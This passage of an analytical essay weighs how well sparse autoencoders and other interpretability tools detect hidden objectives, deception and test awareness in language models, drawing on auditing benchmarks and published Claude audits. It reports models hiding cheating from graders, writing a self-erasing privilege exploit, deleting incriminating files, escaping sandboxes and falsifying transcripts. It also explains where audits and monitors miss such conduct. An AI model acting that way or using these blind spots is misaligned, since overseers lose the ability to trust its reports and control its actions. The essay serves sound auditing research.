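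The cutoff at 50 latents could also exclude many that matter. It would have left out the Lakers and California latents that helped Claude 3 Sonnet name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played, because neither was among the 50 most active.

The coherence filter is a bigger concern for detecting planning and deception. It keeps tokens whose latents share a theme, which suits a behaviour with a topic, such as AI regulation. A lie to a customer about a refund might involve latents for a failed payment, the customer's mood and a polite reassurance. Those have no common theme, so the filter could easily discard them as noise and remove the combinations that an auditor of strategic behaviour needs, even if the SAE had captured every part. Filtering was reasonable because the raw lists were too long and noisy for the agent to use, and a threshold of 0.4 gave the best results on the models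 used for tuning.

The labels may also be out of date. They describe what each latent meant in the original Llama, but the latent in the replication shows that training can give an existing latent a new role. An agent that sees the label "chemistry terminology" next to a film recommendation therefore has no reason to investigate the latent further.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without having an agent investigate. In one test, they gave a model all of a tool's output and asked it to guess the behaviour. In the other, a judge was given the behaviour and decided whether each piece of output pointed towards it. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

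The clearest SAE example comes from the models that fake solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The tool returned latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are very close to the planted behaviour. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the solutions worked. The dictionary had captured something relevant, the latents were accurately labelled, and the filter had let them through, but the agent didn't recognise what they meant.

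Conversational tools have the same problem. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On the document-trained behaviours that batch completion reliably revealed, the agent with plain completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Some tools also hindered the agent. When given summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did without them, and it spent half of those runs testing ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made models claim faults they didn't have.

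Hindsight explains part of the gap. A judge who knows that a model fakes its test results will immediately see why a latent for input formats matters, but an auditor has to think of that explanation among hundreds of others. A more capable agent would presumably think of it more often.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Marks and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learned | One aim behind many habits | One behaviour per model |
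| What the SAE trained on | Text that included the documents about the aim | Activations of the original Llama |
| Which text the auditor could examine | Its own choice | 50 fixed prompts |
| Who read the latents | Teams of researchers | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Result | Both SAE teams succeeded | Little benefit from SAEs |

No experiment changes only one of these rows, so we don't know how much each contributes. The rerun of the Marks game with agents suggests that the auditor matters a great deal. The dictionary's training text matters too, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an SAE trained without the documents did not reliably help on the Marks model. However, the one good SAE result in AuditBench came from an SAE without any special training, on a behaviour involving AI regulation, which ordinary text covers well. A general dictionary may work reasonably well for planted behaviours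 on familiar topics but badly for those that depend on a new idea, such as a fictitious theory of reward models.

For these reasons, the AuditBench result is weak evidence that SAEs fail to capture the planted behaviours. It is much stronger evidence that giving an agent a pre-made list of labelled latents is not a good way to help it. The second finding matters at least as much as the first to an auditor who plans to use such a list.

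### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Fine-tuning may put a behaviour into a model in an unusually tidy way. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that subtracts a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and writes the difference as a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

W_tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a direction, and each σ is a size. Keeping only the first piece isolates the planted behaviour, so most of the relevant change is in that piece. AuditBench's training method is partly responsible for this concentration, because it plants each behaviour with an add-on that can change a weight matrix by at most 64 such pieces, while the matrix has thousands of dimensions. A habit that develops over a model's whole training has no such limit and may be much more spread out.

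Planted behaviours should be easier to find than natural ones, so a tool that struggles with them is unlikely to work on harder cases. For SAEs, however, planted behaviours can also be harder to find, because a dictionary trained on the original model learns from activations that don't contain the planted behaviour, whereas a natural behaviour would be present in them.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses to real users' prompts and looked for causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range that the arithmetic doesn't give. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

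An agent then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and had to say whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or an activation oracle, but it could not run the edited prompt. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. This held for two target models and for agents from three companies. A stronger model spent a night improving the prompts and settings, and it found no benefit from the tools either.

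Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is persuasive. A planted behaviour often shows up as an out-of-place concept. To find a word that a model was trained to keep secret, for example, an auditor can list the concepts active as the model starts its answer and pick out those that don't appear in the prompt. In the case of the random numbers, no concept is out of place, because the names of the inputs and the wrong range are both already in the conversation. The missing fact is that one causes the other. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

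An SAE produces a list of active latents, which can't represent a causal link, so finding one is outside its scope. But sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the other two tools don't use sparse latents and they failed too. The link may be visible only in the model's weights or in an attribution graph, or current tools may extract information from the activations poorly. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt, so nobody knows how well a perfect tool would do on this test.

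### Do these habits involve planning or strategy?

Most of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, such as flattering people or growing more excitable as a conversation goes on, don't require a model to anticipate anything. A few look more strategic. One model secretly steers conversations to make the user emotionally attached, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when it believes that it is generating training data. Even these could be habits triggered by a certain kind of prompt, learned from thousands of examples that showed the model what to write without explaining why.

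The secrecy is also less like deception than it looks. The *AuditBench* announcement reports that, before any secrecy training, document-trained models confessed to their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, but conversation-trained models did so on only about 9%. The document-trained models had read descriptions of themselves. Many of the conversation-trained models may have had a habit without representing that they had it. If so, their denials were false but sincere, and an SAE that showed no sign of deception at that stage would be correct. The Marks model is a better stand-in for a strategic liar, because it generalised to biases it had never practised and its denial serves its aim. It is unknown whether the model works out each time that denial serves its aim or has simply learned to deny.

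Planted behaviours are also limited to what researchers can already describe. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) argues for measuring progress in auditing with scores of this kind. Richard Ngo objected in a comment that the best science develops new concepts, which can't be scored against the old ones. The objection has some force for dictionaries, because an auditing game with a known answer doesn't reward finding something nobody had thought to look for.

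None of these audits shows that an SAE omitted a behaviour, because none tested for this. Researchers could do so fairly simply with a planted behaviour by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model responds to prompts that normally trigger the behaviour. If the behaviour disappeared but the model's ordinary abilities survived, the dictionary would have left out something the behaviour needs. If the behaviour persisted, the latents would contain the necessary information, and researchers would still have to find it.

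## Audits of released models, and what a clean result shows

A company that is about to release a model has no answer key to check its auditors' findings against. Anthropic has published several dictionary-based audits of such models. The earliest is in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the document in which Anthropic reports how it tested the model. Anthropic believed this was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

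### Signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran an early version and the final version of the model on the same text, then ranked the SAE's latents by how much their average activation changed between the two. This let them search for changes without deciding in advance which ones to look for.

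On four sets of tests that tempt a model into misconduct, the latents whose activations had risen most included some for fake or fictional content. One for "fake or suspicious content" had the largest rise on two of the sets. Other latents with large rises responded to machine-generated text and to discussions of AI safety. On one set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the latents there can't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

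The finding depended on careful labelling. The researchers had replaced the automatic labels of all four latents they singled out, and the same top-ten lists also include latents for word fragments and for colons in structured data. The "fake or suspicious content" latent appears to be the one that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues later read with the Jacobian lens. The passages that activate it most strongly look like ordinary science, so someone working from automatic labels might have passed over it.

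During training, the model had also become more likely to write that it was being tested. Models rarely misbehave when they write this, so Anthropic wanted to know how much of the model's good conduct depended on recognising a test. To find out, the researchers suppressed 14 directions related to test awareness, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE latents, and four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real.

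On 100 prompts from one set, the unmodified model mentioned testing more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. For most directions, misconduct stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no misconduct, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the increase. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts without any intervention. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, suppression raised misconduct from none to at most a few cases, and on a set about financial crime it had no effect.

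The added misconduct was mostly compliance with harmful instructions rather than pursuit of the model's own aims. In one run, the model deleted files that incriminated it. The model normally refused that prompt without mentioning a test, which suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. The intervention may also simply have made the model reason less well.

The directions from paired prompts were computed without a dictionary. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, cites this case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as an example of simple steering outperforming complex methods. The SAE was mainly useful for distinguishing test awareness from the other changes.

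Anthropic also reports that the comparison surfaced no latents for deception or secrecy, but warns that the experiments are "far from airtight". The method compares two versions of a model, so it would not flag a deceptive tendency that was equally strong in both. It also averages over tokens, so a brief moment of deceptive intent could easily rank below a change in formatting. A latent that fires at 20 on one token of a 2,000-token transcript adds 0.01 to the average, the same as a punctuation latent that rises by 0.1 on every tenth token.

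### Cover-ups and hidden reasoning in the audits of 2026

Anthropic also used an SAE to monitor training for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that model's system card, an automated pipeline selected latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress, then flagged sampled transcripts on which those latents reached the 99th percentile of activation. If the percentile comes from the same transcripts, the pipeline flags about as many for an honest model as for a dishonest one, so only the content of the flagged transcripts is informative. The pipeline also can't flag a concept that nobody chose to monitor.

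The most striking results come from two coding sessions at Anthropic with earlier versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files. According to Anthropic, the model added code to a configuration file that would run with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and designed the code to disable itself afterwards. Latents for strategic manipulation were active during the clean-up, and one for concealed or deceptive actions was active as the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit.

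In the other session, the model had been told not to read records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying latents were active while it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked answer but widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious, while latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active.

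These cases are strong evidence that a dictionary can capture some strategic concealment in a model that nobody deliberately trained to deceive. In the second session, the latents seem to separate the accident from the cover-up. But a person could have caught both cover-ups by reading what the model wrote. It called its workaround "sneaky" and wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The latents may partly have been responding to those words, so we can't tell from these cases what a dictionary would show if the model had written nothing incriminating.

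Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in prose, have provided more evidence about reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training transcript in which Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. The false variable was visible in the code, but the model had written nothing about misleading a grader.

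Anthropic also used an NLA to look for test awareness across its simulated audits of Mythos Preview. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, which the model mostly did not put in writing, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, roughly 0.3% showed awareness.

Other investigations started from odd behaviour. An automated behavioural audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes overrode a tool's result, as with the calculator that returned 492. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used the NLA to read the model's activations. The NLA's output mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the conflicting answer. They therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. The model's replies in the wrong language were also visible before anyone read its activations.

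Test awareness remains a concern in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Claude Fable 5 system card, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk. In 6% of episodes, the awareness was actively exploitative. It affected how the model presented its work more than the code itself.

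### When an active latent is not a warning

Two further results for Mythos Preview make latents harder to use as alarms. In one transcript, the model was searching a computer for login credentials it had not been given. Anthropic found that amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the latent also reduced the searching, but the model then continued the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification stopped it. A very active latent for unsafe code may therefore mean that the model is about to refuse.

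The researchers also tried to explain why some kinds of misconduct became more common during post-training. This was difficult because the causal effects of individual latents often changed too. They found no clear relationship between how much a latent affected behaviour and how much its activation had shifted. This weakens the approach used on Sonnet 4.5, which relied on activation shifts to decide what to examine. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases was enough to find the cause.

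### Incidents outside the laboratory's own audits

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) lists the incident among those that Anthropic's interpretability team has helped investigate, and says such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

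Investigators don't always have that option. In the same month, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts (Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). The agents had researched how to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR could not query the main model involved, and according to OpenAI, neither could its own researchers.

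Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in the reports by METR and OpenAI. A dictionary might have helped to check the falsified transcripts, but nobody appears to have used one, so the incident is not evidence of what dictionaries miss. OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning, a simpler safeguard, was not running either. OpenAI stated that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

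### How much a clean audit lowers the risk

The Mythos Preview cases show that dictionaries can reveal some strategic content. They can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases the tools missed in a released model.

The value of a clean result depends heavily on how often the audit misses hidden objectives. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that the audit raises a false alarm on 5% of the 900 harmless ones. It then clears 855 harmless models, along with every model whose hidden objective it misses.

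| Hidden objectives the audit catches | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit | Chance after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 855 | 1.2% | 67% |
| 50% | 50 | 855 | 5.5% | 50% or more |
| 10% | 90 | 855 | 9.5% | 18% |

For the middle row, the exact chance after an alarm is 50 / (50 + 45), or 53%. The general rule is easiest to write in odds, where a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

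odds after a clean audit = odds before × (1 − catch rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

With a catch rate of 90%, a clean result divides the odds of a hidden objective by about nine and a half. With a catch rate of 10%, it reduces them by only about 5%, and if the catch rate were as low as the false alarm rate, it would not change them. Alarms remain informative at low catch rates. Even in the worst audit in the table, an alarm nearly doubles the chance of a hidden objective. A tool can therefore be worth using for the problems it finds and still provide almost no reassurance when it finds none.

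Nobody knows which row applies when an SAE is used to look for strategic deception in a released model. The AuditBench success rates come from tests of planted habits with one particular agent. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

Auditors could get some idea of a tool's catch rate from cases where the model states what the tool is looking for. If a model writes that it is being tested, a tool that reads its activations ought to find test awareness nearby. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accidentally ran a check of this kind on Opus 4.6. They applied an NLA to 50 random tokens from each response in 16 sets of tests. On ten of the sets, the NLA found awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned it. But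 on the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but the NLA's descriptions didn't mention a test even right beside the written remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the NLA's figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

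### Why two tools with one dictionary add little

Suppose an auditor runs two tools on 1,000 models, 100 of which have hidden objectives. Each tool catches 50% of the hidden objectives and raises false alarms on 5% of the 900 harmless models. If the tools' errors are independent, 25 models with hidden objectives and about 812 harmless models pass both. The chance that a model has a hidden objective then falls from 10% to 5.5% after one clean result and to 3.0% after two.

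Now suppose both tools rely on the same dictionary, which captures only 60% of hidden objectives. Each tool catches five in six of those, so it still catches 50% overall. Both tools miss the 40 models whose objectives the dictionary leaves out, and fewer than two of the other 60 get past both. About 42 dangerous models therefore pass, and two clean results lower the chance that a model is dangerous only to 4.9%.

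A third tool of the same kind would be useless. It would flag about 3% of the remaining dangerous models but 5% of the harmless ones, so a third clean result would slightly raise the estimated probability of a hidden objective.

The checks in a real audit can easily overlap. If an audit compares versions of a model by their latents, monitors transcripts for active latents and draws an attribution graph, all using the same SAE, none of these checks can show what that SAE has omitted. Tools can also share a layer or training text. Behavioural tests share a different weakness, because a model that recognises tests may behave well on all of them.

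Using different kinds of tools helps, but it's hard to know how much. On the model that Marks and colleagues trained, an NLA could reveal the hidden aim where an SAE at the same layer did not reliably help, so the two tools don't miss all the same things. In the audit of Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the NLA's readings of test awareness with those of a linear probe and found only weak agreement. That could mean that the two tools miss different cases, which would be useful, or that one of them produces mostly noise. The researchers described the probe as somewhat noisy and had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged.

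### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given SAE research a lower priority when it announced a broader change in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, with progress measured by experiment. They write, in a passage Henry quotes, that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda that year, said Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead and saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

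Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable.

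The change also reflects a growing need to read models' activations, which becomes more important if models write down less of what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

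DeepMind's and Anthropic's decisions are evidence against treating a clean dictionary audit as sufficient, since the people with the best access to the models and tools evidently don't treat it that way. Neither decision shows that sparse dictionaries are structurally unable to represent plans or deception, because DeepMind's case is largely about usefulness on current problems and Anthropic's is partly about urgency.

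Some researchers still defend the older aim. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people do this work, and lists Chris Olah and Lee Sharkey among them. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can trace in advance how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that if interpretability has to beat methods that take less work on a practical score, only the research that does so will survive, even if it explains little. The essay gives NLAs as an example, because a reader can't trace a description back to the part of the activation that led to it, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for.

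That criticism of NLAs is fair, but it doesn't make full decomposition any more achievable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, Goodfire, 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly. In an old image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% did. If this holds for the behaviours that auditors care about, full understanding may be possible, but through neurons rather than learned dictionaries.

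### What an audit report should disclose

A reader can judge a clean result only by knowing where the auditors looked and how well their tools work there. Most basically, a report should name the layers the tools covered. The SAE for Sonnet 4.5 covered one layer in the middle of the model, and *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview audit, places that model's SAE at one layer about two thirds of the way through. A report should also name the parts of the computation that the tools did not decompose, such as attention.

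An audit should also report the reconstruction error, measured on the transcripts under audit and not just on web text. Anthropic checked that the error of Sonnet 4.5's SAE stayed stable between versions of the model, but its description of that check did not give the size of the error. The reported figure should leave out any dominant direction, since a few enormous activations can make a poor reconstruction look nearly perfect. NLAs need a further check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA that started from implausible descriptions and reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary NLAs did, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

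The prompts matter because a tool can't reveal a behaviour that nothing in the text triggers. Anthropic lists eight sets of prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and discloses that one set of tests closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so the model may have recognised those tests more easily than it would recognise others. A report on monitoring should also state how many transcripts the tools processed, which latents they monitored and what threshold triggered an alarm. Audit reports should record the version of each tool as well. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved Jacobian lens that shows intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, so a result that was clean with the original lens might not be clean with the new one.

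Tests on known cases, with the misses and false alarms counted, matter most. A developer needs 29 successes without a miss to be 95% confident that a tool catches more than 90% of cases, because a tool that caught only 90% would still catch 28 out of 28 about 5.2% of the time. Five successes in a row are enough to rule out a rate of 50% or less with the same confidence. These results apply only to cases like the ones tested, so a tool that finds 29 planted habits may still miss a strategy that a model developed by itself.

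Finally, auditors should report what access they had and who controlled publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a good example in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR. They disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, and that it made no redactions. Auditors of a model's internals should likewise report who could run the model and read its activations. They should also report whether the developer has kept the model and the transcripts, so that someone with a better tool can repeat the audit later.
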